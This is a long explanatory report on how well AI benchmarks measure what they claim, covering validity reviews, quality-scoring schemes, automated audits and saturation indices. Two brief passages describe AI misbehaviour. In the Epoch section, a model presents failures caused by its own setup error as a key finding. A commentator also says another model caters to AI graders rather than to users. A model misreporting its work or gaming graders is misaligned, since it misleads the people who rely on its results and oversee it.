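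The paper reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse material from existing benchmarks. A new benchmark that does this inherits the old one's faults, and models are more likely to have been trained on its questions. The paper's recommendations instead give 38.2% for benchmarks and human exams together, which is impossible if 42.6% is right. This is probably a slip, because elsewhere the paper uses 38.2% for exams and other existing sources.

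Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted generously, including papers whose creators merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A benchmark whose paper makes no argument for its validity may still be valid, but an assessor who wants to use it has to supply that argument.

The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two people reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and everything after 2024. It gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how widely it is used. Still, two other papers support the general picture. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 items of advice from 52 studies of evaluation practice and also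 found construct validity to be a key challenge. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that evaluators of AI agents have paid it limited attention.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
| --- | --- |
| Define the phenomenon | Defined, but nobody has separated the reading from the reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Slips in calculation can lower the score |
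| Build a representative dataset | Varied questions with human checks, no rewordings |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, as the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs held-back questions and a canary string, a marker that helps to trace leaked copies |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, repeated runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Missing from the original paper |
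| Justify construct validity | Comparison with older maths datasets, but no account of the link to logical reasoning |

The list works for both existing and new benchmarks, and an assessor can answer much of it from the benchmark's paper. Error analysis is probably the most useful item for an outside assessor, because it needs only the model's answers. If most failures on a reasoning test are formatting mistakes, the test is measuring formatting. Other checklists convert items like these into a grade, but a good grade doesn't show that the benchmark suits a particular claim, because the creators' construct may differ from the assessor's.

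### A tie on an index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

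*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores as percentages of a rubric, a list of what a good piece of work should have. It explains that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over, and that 65% is still a failed task. In one example, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment and set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A benchmark with tidy questions and known answers would rarely catch such a mistake.

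The two kinds of measurement had agreed a month earlier. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65% on the work tasks, and Lee reported index scores of 166 and 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Then, in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. So both companies' newer models gained several points on the index, but only Anthropic's gained on the work tasks. That pattern is suggestive, but a change in a few tasks between the rounds could also produce it.

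One explanation is that a single number hides different strengths. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Two systems can tie overall and still differ considerably on a particular mix of work. Another explanation is that the result depends on who or what does the grading. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, says in the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, human graders would rate it lower than automatic ones. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

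The index is poor evidence for the claim "B would do our research work better than A", and a direct test on a sample of that work is much better. This does not make the index invalid, because it is meant to measure general capability across many benchmarks, while Epoch's work is one fairly unusual job that combines research, writing, data analysis and graphic design at a single organisation.

The sample is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{11}$, or about 7.5 points, so a 17-point gap is 2.3 standard errors. If the standard deviation were 35 points, the same gap would be only 1.6 standard errors.

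A different set of work tasks puts a different model first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it expects frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they call it bad at software engineering. An outside criterion is therefore also a measurement that depends on how good work is defined and which tasks are sampled.

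The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects and counts a project only if human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time, so the same work could score 90% under a rubric that gives credit for each requirement and 35% under this all-or-nothing rule.

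The threshold claim is better supported than the comparison. None of the six models in Hong's test, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard. An assessor could therefore advise a similar organisation against using either of those two for such work without supervision, even without knowing which is better.

### BenchBrowser and the coverage of an intended use

Reading thousands of test items to check their coverage is slow, and the title of a benchmark is a poor guide to its contents. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool for the purpose. The user describes an intended use in ordinary words, and the tool returns the closest items from about 70,000 in more than 20 benchmark suites. It works in three stages:

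1. A language model rewrites the description as three invented test questions in different formats. A phrase such as "instruction following" resembles no actual test item, and an invented question does.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, finds the stored items nearest to the invented questions.
3. A judge model removes items that are plainly off the subject.

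A search takes about five seconds. For broad topics such as law, the judge considered 89% of the search's top 20 results at least partly relevant, compared with 53% for an ordinary keyword method. For concrete applications such as studying for a particular exam, the search's figure fell to 56%. Assessors' claims are usually closer to concrete applications than to broad topics.

To test coverage, the researchers kept an ability fixed and changed one detail. For "write a function in Python", 87% of the retrieved items were relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high "programming" score in these suites may therefore mostly measure Python. The share of relevant items varied less for stories, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

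These percentages depend on the judge model. Ten practitioners made 4,260 relevance judgments on a wider set of searches, and the rank correlation between their judgments and the model's was only 0.15 to 0.50, depending on the kind of search. On uses that already have a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners rated the results 0.58 for relevance on average, and the model rated them 0.88. The gap between Python and Go is probably too wide for this much error to explain, but the gap between horror and romance (58% and 63%) may not be.

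Diddee and colleagues also asked whether relevant items from other sources rank models in the same order as a dedicated benchmark. They ran eight models on both and compared the orders using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that the two orders rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Eight models make 28 pairs, so agreement on 21 and disagreement on 7 gives a $\tau$ of 0.5. Because small sets of items give unstable rankings whatever their source, the researchers also measured how well an equally small sample from the dedicated benchmark reproduced that benchmark's full ranking. They counted only the shortfall from that baseline as real disagreement.

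The shortfall was small for some uses and large for others. The models that led on a dedicated multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on Hinduism items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation of a text. One of those items is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model could complete it with little knowledge of the religion. Similarly, a search for puzzle-solving returned questions about counting coloured objects and a request for help from someone new to crosswords. Such disagreement partly reflects the benchmarks and partly reflects the retrieval of items by topic, and a user has to read the items to know which.

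### Validation with a deadline

Full validation may take more time than an assessor has. Hand-grading work tasks, as Epoch does, is far more laborious than running a benchmark, and models don't stay current for long. Fable 5.1 was a joint leader in Epoch's report of 26 October, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the index. A newer model could easily replace the one being studied before a study of whether benchmark scores predict harm in use is finished.

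The objection is right about outside criteria and consequences, which an assessor with two weeks can rarely study. It is weaker for the other evidence, because much of that is about the benchmark rather than the model. One group can collect this evidence and many assessors can use it, as long as they check that their own purpose is similar to the one it was collected for.

The easiest way to fix a validity problem is to narrow the claim. "A complied with more of this benchmark's privacy requests than B" needs much less support than "A is worse for privacy". But the narrower claim is also less useful to the company that asked, so an assessor can't keep narrowing it indefinitely.

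An assessor can also read a sample of the prompts in an hour or so. Suppose the assessor in the privacy case picks 50 prompts at random from a large benchmark and checks whether each one concerns someone's private information. If all 50 do, the share of stray prompts in the whole benchmark is probably below 6%, by the rule of thumb that finding none in a sample of $n$ puts the 95% upper limit near $3/n$. If 15 of them are about something else, the assessor knows to remove the stray prompts or use another benchmark.

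The scorer needs checking in the same way. With unsafe rates of 30 and 22 in 100, the assessor has 52 replies to read. If 9 of A's 30 are warnings that the judge model misread, and only 1 of B's 22 is, both models have 21 unsafe replies and the difference disappears. A sample of the replies that the judge passed as safe is also worth reading, because the judge may have missed harmful ones. Someone who knows how fraudsters obtain personal details would spot more of these than the assessor would, and could read all the replies in an afternoon.

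## Quality scores: grading the benchmarks themselves

An assessor with ten candidate benchmarks may not have time to read through them all, and existing quality scores could shorten the list. Some researchers grade a benchmark's papers and code against a list of good practices. Others calculate statistics from many models' scores, or inspect the individual tasks for faults. The same benchmark can do well under one method and badly under another.

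### BetterBench

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed checklist in *BetterBench*. They developed its 46 criteria by reviewing the literature on benchmarking and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They then graded 24 benchmarks, 16 for foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots) and 8 for other AI systems.

| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average score |
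| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Defines the tested ability, involves domain experts, gives human and random performance | 10.8 |
| Implementation | Provides evaluation code and a script to reproduce the results, reports uncertainty | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Explains how the creators built it, states limitations and licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Someone checked the code within the last year, users can report problems | 9.6 |

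A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its creators mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two researchers scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a final score. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good. A fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because nobody can grade the retirement of a benchmark that is still in use.

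The benchmarks scored highest on average for design and by far the lowest for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing the original results, and the creators of 14 had neither evaluated the same model repeatedly nor reported uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had been reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

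Every criterion has equal weight, which has odd effects on the stage averages because some stages have far fewer criteria than others. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief by Reuel and colleagues, lists 14 criteria for design, 11 for implementation, 19 for documentation and 3 for maintenance (47 in total, not 46). Naming a contact person can therefore raise a benchmark's maintenance average by 5 points, while starting to report uncertainty raises its implementation average by 1.4 at most. Reuel and colleagues accept that a developer could collect points on the easy criteria, but argue that doing so would still improve the benchmark. That is probably true, but an assessor who sees only the average can't tell which criteria the benchmark met, so the scores for each criterion, which they publish on the project's website, are more useful.

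The checklist leaves out construct validity, because judging it would take experts in each field. A benchmark could define privacy carefully, come with working code and a contact person, and still consist mostly of prompts about financial fraud. None of the five safety benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran is among the 24, so the assessor in the privacy case would have to grade them.

### BenchmarkCards

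A description can be more helpful than a grade for deciding whether a benchmark suits a particular purpose. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard card with fields for a benchmark's goal, data, scoring, limitations, validation and out-of-scope uses. Its cards distinguish two well-known benchmarks that people might both file under "harmful content". BBQ tests for social bias in answers to questions, while RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model continues a text with something toxic. A company that wants to filter offensive output needs RealToxicityPrompts.

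Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini draft 100 cards from the benchmarks' papers. Ten users reviewed sample cards and mostly liked them, but wanted example questions and direct comparisons with similar benchmarks. Of the 25 benchmark creators who responded, 10 said their card was correct or needed only minor changes. That is weaker than the paper's claim that creators "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy. Some entries are also unhelpful. The BBQ card gives "Deploying models without addressing biases" as the out-of-scope use, but that isn't a use of the benchmark.

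*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that also writes cards automatically but checks their individual statements against the sources. Neither project settles who will keep the cards up to date, a problem Sokol and colleagues acknowledge.

### Benchmark² and its three measures

Statistical grading needs only the scores of a group of models. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open models from four families on 15 benchmarks, five each for mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. They calculated three measures for each benchmark.

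Ranking consistency is a benchmark's average agreement with the others in its domain. If $r_i$ is the order in which benchmark $i$ ranks the models, and the domain has $n$ benchmarks, it is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\tau(r_i, r_j)$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, as in the BenchBrowser study.

Discriminability is the spread of the models' scores relative to their average, with a reduction for near-ties:

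$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\bar{s}_i}\sqrt{d_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\bar{s}_i$ is their mean, and $d_i$ is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points.

Capability alignment depends on how often a weaker model beats a stronger one from the same family. Qian and colleagues treat the model with more parameters as the stronger. An inversion is a question that the smaller model answers correctly and the larger one gets wrong. If inversions make up a share $v$ of all such comparisons, the measure is

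$$e^{-12v}$$

It is 1 with no inversions and 0.55 with 5%. The researchers chose the 12 because it spread the benchmarks out well. Their combined score weights alignment at 0.4 and the other two measures at 0.3 each, after rescaling consistency to run from 0 to 1.

Eight of the 15 results show the range:

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
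| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BBH | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| IFEval | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Qian and colleagues recommend a discriminability above 0.2 and an alignment above 0.6 as minimum standards. Only five of the 15 benchmarks meet both.

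AIME 2024 ranks first overall, although its results agree least with those of its peer benchmarks. The 11 models scored between 0 and 53% on AIME and between 49% and 87% on MATH-500. The range on AIME is about 1.4 times as wide, but its discriminability score is 4.6 times as high, largely because the formula divides by the average score, which favours hard tests.

Dividing by the average causes a worse problem for safety benchmarks, because discriminability then depends on whether the assessor reports safe or unsafe rates. Suppose a group of models has an average unsafe rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring near-ties, discriminability is 0.5. If the assessor reports the same results as safe rates, the average becomes 80% and discriminability falls to 0.125.

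AIME's scores also rest on very little data. The 2024 competition had 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A lead of one question counts as a meaningful difference, even though the standard error of a 50% score is 9 points. Ten pairs of models per question give 300 comparisons, and an alignment of 0.85 corresponds to four inversions. Four more would lower it to 0.73. A hard test also has an advantage, because a small model that gets everything wrong can't cause an inversion. On a multiple-choice test such as SIQA, a small model can guess correctly, so some of the inversions that Qian and colleagues attribute to SIQA's design may be due to luck.

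The researchers also used discriminability and alignment to select the best 35% of the questions. The shortened tests ranked the models almost as the full tests did ($\tau$ = 0.93), but a random selection of questions did nearly as well ($\tau$ = 0.91). The chosen questions had a clearer advantage in how stable the rankings were when the researchers resampled the questions (0.69, against 0.59 for the random selection).

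### New constructs and larger models

A benchmark designed to measure an ability that existing tests miss will probably rank models differently from those tests, and ranking consistency penalizes it for that difference. If its ranking were unrelated to its peers' rankings, it would lose about 0.11 from its combined score compared with a benchmark whose average $\tau$ is 0.75. AIME's first place suggests that this loss is moderate.

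Agreement between benchmarks can also be mistaken for quality. Benchmarks that share a judge model, as three in the privacy case do, can agree because of that model's mistakes. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to grade benchmarks is circular. They chose widely used benchmarks as the reference and added two measures that don't depend on other benchmarks. But widely used benchmarks can share faults too, so choosing them as the reference only partly answers the objection.

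Capability alignment is a poor fit for many safety benchmarks. A small model asked for a phone fraud script may produce something too vague to use, while a larger model from the same family writes one that works. A scorer that checks for specific harmful details would correctly rate the small model as safer. If the smaller model is rated safer in 20% of comparisons, alignment is $e^{-2.4}$, or about 0.09, and Qian and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as a sign of significant quality problems. They didn't test any safety benchmarks. Ordering the models by expected safety instead wouldn't help much, because the assessor is usually trying to find out how safe they are.

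### The automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Statistics on models' scores can miss faults in a benchmark's questions. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the results that developers reported for 117 models to grade 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains, and how widely developers of capable models use them. It ranked Humanity's Last Exam first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* found major faults in 137 of the 500 questions it sampled from the same benchmark, or 27%. Both results can be right, since a benchmark may separate models well on its good questions and still contain many bad ones.

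The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The researchers included benchmarks that recurred in developers' release reports for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, as well as benchmarks from the 2025 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They left out benchmarks without a checkable right answer.

An AI agent first collected each benchmark's files. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then examined the tasks for faults in the instructions, the software environment or the evaluation. Difficulty alone did not count as a fault. To judge severity, the agent considered whether most of five experienced developers in the field, given the prompt, would be able to reliably produce a solution that the tests would accept. A fault was major if no amount of expertise could make up for it, and minor if a competent person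 could work around it.

The agent found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults (13.2%), and safety had the highest (42.2%), just above medicine. About half of the faults in safety benchmarks concerned evaluation, which often relies on judge models. Rates for single benchmarks varied even more. The agent flagged 5 of 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and none of 60 in AIME. An assessor should therefore look up the rate for each benchmark instead of relying on the average for its field.

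The best confirmation came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line, who hadn't seen the audit. They had proposed repairs for 21 faults beyond routine fixes, and the audit had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The researchers also checked 56 major findings by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If 73% of all major findings were fully correct, the overall rate of major faults would fall from 25.7% to about 19%, though including faults that the agent missed would raise it. The 56 findings came from 12 frontier benchmarks, so the rate of false alarms may well differ for academic safety benchmarks.

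Faulty tasks can change conclusions about models. When the researchers removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a similar result from BenchMarker, a tool used to review twelve multiple-choice benchmarks: removing badly written questions changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. But the remaining questions may differ from the full set in subject or difficulty, so a fairer test would be to repair the bad questions and run every model again.

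Some serious faults are much easier to find. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty submission scored 0.645 on ComtradeBench. An assessor can test any benchmark with an empty submission in a few minutes.

The 42.2% figure for safety is too high because the audit counted BenchmarkCards, the documentation scheme, as a safety benchmark, although it doesn't test models. The agent flagged 197 of the 200 BenchmarkCards "tasks". Without them, the rate for safety is 39.2%, which is still high. Nobody could have spotted the mistake from the percentage alone.

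### Auditing the audit

Mistakes of this sort are the subject of Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*. They looked at audits that edit a benchmark's questions to see whether the score moves only when it should. A change of format or wording should make little difference, while a change to the property being tested should usually make a large one. They compared the two with a ratio:

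$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{property}}|}{\max(|\Delta_{\text{format}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{wording}}|,\ 0.01)}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average size of the change in score. If changing the property moves the score by 0.30 and the larger of the other two changes is 0.05, the ratio is 6. But if a programming error keeps the format and wording edits from reaching the scorer, the denominator drops to 0.01, the ratio rises to 30, and the benchmark appears excellent.

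That error is one of five that Li and colleagues found in their own work:

| Error | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Edits don't reach the scorer | Changes to answer labels had no effect on the prompts the scorer used for TruthfulQA and BBQ |
| A text-matching rule misses answers | The rule could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong |
| The scorer departs from the benchmark's own method | A model got 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, apparently for fairness, because the code counted the stereotyped sentence as correct |
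| The error bars ignore pairing | Resampling original and edited questions separately gave an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of 9.5 |
| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ a fair model should not change its answer when the demographic group changes, so a low ratio may be good |

The BBQ case has no technical fix. One model's answers didn't change, which could mean that the benchmark was broken or that the model was perfectly fair. The model also scored 34% on three-option questions, so it may have been guessing.

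Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit:

1. At least 80% of the edits reach the prompt that the scorer uses, and any text-matching rule can read 95% of the answers.
2. The model beats guessing on the original questions by at least two standard errors.
3. Format or wording edits move the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio doesn't have a tiny denominator.
4. The uncertainty calculation keeps each question together with its edited versions.
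5. The report states whether the score ought to change or stay the same when the tested property changes.
6. After every repair to the scoring code, someone inspects the scorer's output and adds a test that would catch the original error.

The sixth check comes from experience, because repairing one scoring error introduced another. A benchmark whose scores really are unaffected by rewording can't pass the third check. Withholding the ratio is still sensible in that case, but the failure doesn't count against the benchmark.

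None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks, but none could have, because Li and colleagues had only proposed the last two checks and not yet put them into practice. The study also covers only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and five benchmarks, with 200 questions per benchmark and a single prompt template. It shows that these errors can occur and produce believable numbers, but it doesn't measure how common they are in other people's audits.

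Their main request is that auditors publish a record of the errors they found, including each wrong number and how much the correction changed it. Statistical grading would also benefit from this practice. Qian and colleagues write that they used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word, but their list of settings gives a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random. The difference could affect AIME's alignment score, which is based on only four inversions.

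### Using a grade to choose a benchmark

A bad grade is often more informative than a good one. If an empty submission passes, or the scorer rewards the wrong answer, the assessor should repair or drop the benchmark, whatever claim it is meant to support. A good grade rules out only the faults the graders looked for. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* handles this well by marking checks that nobody ran as "not probed" instead of counting them as passes.

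Suppose an assessor is choosing between two privacy benchmarks, and an audit found major faults in 3% of the tasks in one and 30% in the other. If the assessor has read the prompts and both benchmarks fit the claim, the audit is a good reason to prefer the first. But if only the second asks about people's personal details, the assessor should use it and remove the faulty tasks.

A high discriminability score also doesn't show that a benchmark can separate the two models the company is considering. Qian and colleagues tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and their scores on AIME 2024 varied widely. Zhu and colleagues collected data on newer and mostly stronger models, whose average score on AIME 2025, weighted towards the more capable models, was already about 89%.

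## Saturation: when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected leaderboard results for 60 language-model benchmarks. On one of them, the mathematics test MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The test has 500 questions, so the two models' scores differ by only five questions, and an assessor choosing between the models would learn very little from them.

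Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling can be lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that always answers correctly will score about 90%.

A benchmark has stagnated if the top models can't be told apart but their scores are well below the ceiling. Five models that all score about 40% on a test of legal reasoning might share a weakness, or the test might be too noisy to show their differences. Unlike a saturated benchmark, a stagnated one still has room for higher scores, so it can become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead, as models with tools or longer reasoning have done on some tests.

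Neither condition depends on human scores. Suppose experts average 70% on a test with 2,000 questions, and three models score 75%, 82% and 90%. All three models beat the experts, but the test still ranks them clearly. On another test, the models might all score 40% while people score 95%, so the test can't rank the models even though they all do much worse than people. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition partly because many benchmarks have none, or have scores that were measured inconsistently.

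### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the error expected in that gap. (The discriminability measure in *Benchmark²* uses the spread of a whole group of models, including weak ones.) Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the two scores and $n$ the number of test items. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace $n$ with an effective test size $n^a$. The default is $a = 0.5$, the square root.
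2. Calculate the standard error of the gap, treating the two scores as independent:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n^a} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n^a}}$$

3. Divide the gap by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

4. Convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. The study sorts the results into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

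Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test with 400 items. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(0.0736 + 0.09)/400}$, or about 2 percentage points. The 2-point gap is about 0.99 standard errors, so the index is $e^{-0.99^2}$, or about 0.38.

With $a = 1$, the formula uses all 400 items, as the ordinary standard error does. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.0 points, $R$ rises to 0.99 and the index drops to 0.38, so the same scores now indicate moderate saturation.

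Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the test size, which treats a test with 400 questions as if it had 20. They chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with $a = 1$ the largest would almost never count as saturated. That is a practical reason for shrinking the test size, but no statistical argument leads to the square root in particular.

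When they changed $a$ from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either is saturated.

The size of the effect is easy to work out, because raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$. Applying this to the five benchmarks that the study describes in detail gives:

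| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, $a = 0.5$ | Index, $a = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

All five change bands. The study notes that most changes are between neighbouring bands, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move by three.

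The default setting can make clearly real differences look insignificant. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 11.4-point gap is 8.7 ordinary standard errors, but only 1.2 standard errors with $a = 0.5$, which would fail a conventional significance test.

But $a = 1$ errs in the other direction, because the first and fifth models are picked after the scores are known. If five models each have a true accuracy of 92%, and their errors on a 400-item test are independent, luck alone will put the highest score about 3.2 points above the lowest. With $a = 1$, the formula would typically give an index of around 0.07, which counts as low saturation, even though the models are equally good.

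### Two models on the same questions

Leaderboards usually publish only totals, so the index has to treat the two scores as independent. An assessor who runs both models can instead count only the questions on which they differ, as in the privacy case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI evaluation, also recommends comparing models item by item.

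Suppose that model A gets 32 of the 400 items wrong and model B gets 40 wrong. If both models miss the same 30 items, A alone misses 2 and B alone misses 10. The 2-point gap is then 2.3 standard errors, enough to conclude that A is better on questions like these. If both miss only 16 of the same items, A alone misses 16 and B alone misses 24, and the same gap is 1.3 standard errors. The totals and the saturation index are the same in both cases, so an index of 0.95 is a good reason to expect a tie, but the assessor should still compare the models' answers item by item before reporting one.

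### Age, test size and private test sets

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. With $a = 1$, at most 14 could have stayed at 0.7 or above, since any benchmark with a dozen items or more would need a default index above 0.9 to do so. The study's headline figure of "nearly half" therefore depends heavily on the square root.

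The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top scores are only around 79% and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The formula has no term for how close scores are to the ceiling. The study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model has always reached that estimate. To tell the two conditions apart, an assessor has to look at the scores and estimate the ceiling separately, for instance by checking how many of the failed questions have a correct answer key.

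Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that also included popularity, format, language and how the creators collected the questions. Citation count no longer predicted saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

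Age also partly explains the apparent benefit of several safeguards. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated too, but almost 21 months older. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is the most encouraging result for anyone designing a new test, but the researchers treat it cautiously because the two groups differed so much in age overall.

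The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If two models score 92% and 90%, the index is 0.95 on a test with 400 questions and 0.78 on one with 10,000. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because more questions measure a gap more precisely, but the regression isn't independent evidence for it.

The study found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private, and concludes that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, the difference would not have been statistically significant (two-sided exact test on the counts, p ≈ 0.11). Comparing the index values themselves gives a little more power, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a benefit from privacy.

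Keeping a test private also makes its high scores easier to believe than high scores on a public test, which is the main attraction of newly built private tests. A private test can still saturate simply because models have become good at the task.

The study is also limited by its leaderboards, some of which lacked recent models. The data for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond include nothing newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries. The study also gives the wrong number of questions for GPQA Diamond, 564 instead of 198. Correcting this raises the benchmark's index from 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the same band. Before relying on a published value, an assessor should recalculate the index from current scores, which takes a few minutes.

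### SWE-bench Verified

Assessors can't tell what caused a plateau in the top scores from the scores alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI coding for two years, defective questions and exposure to the benchmark during training can both affect the best models' scores.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of the earlier SWE-bench. Software developers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and 500 were kept. Each task comes from a real problem that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works.

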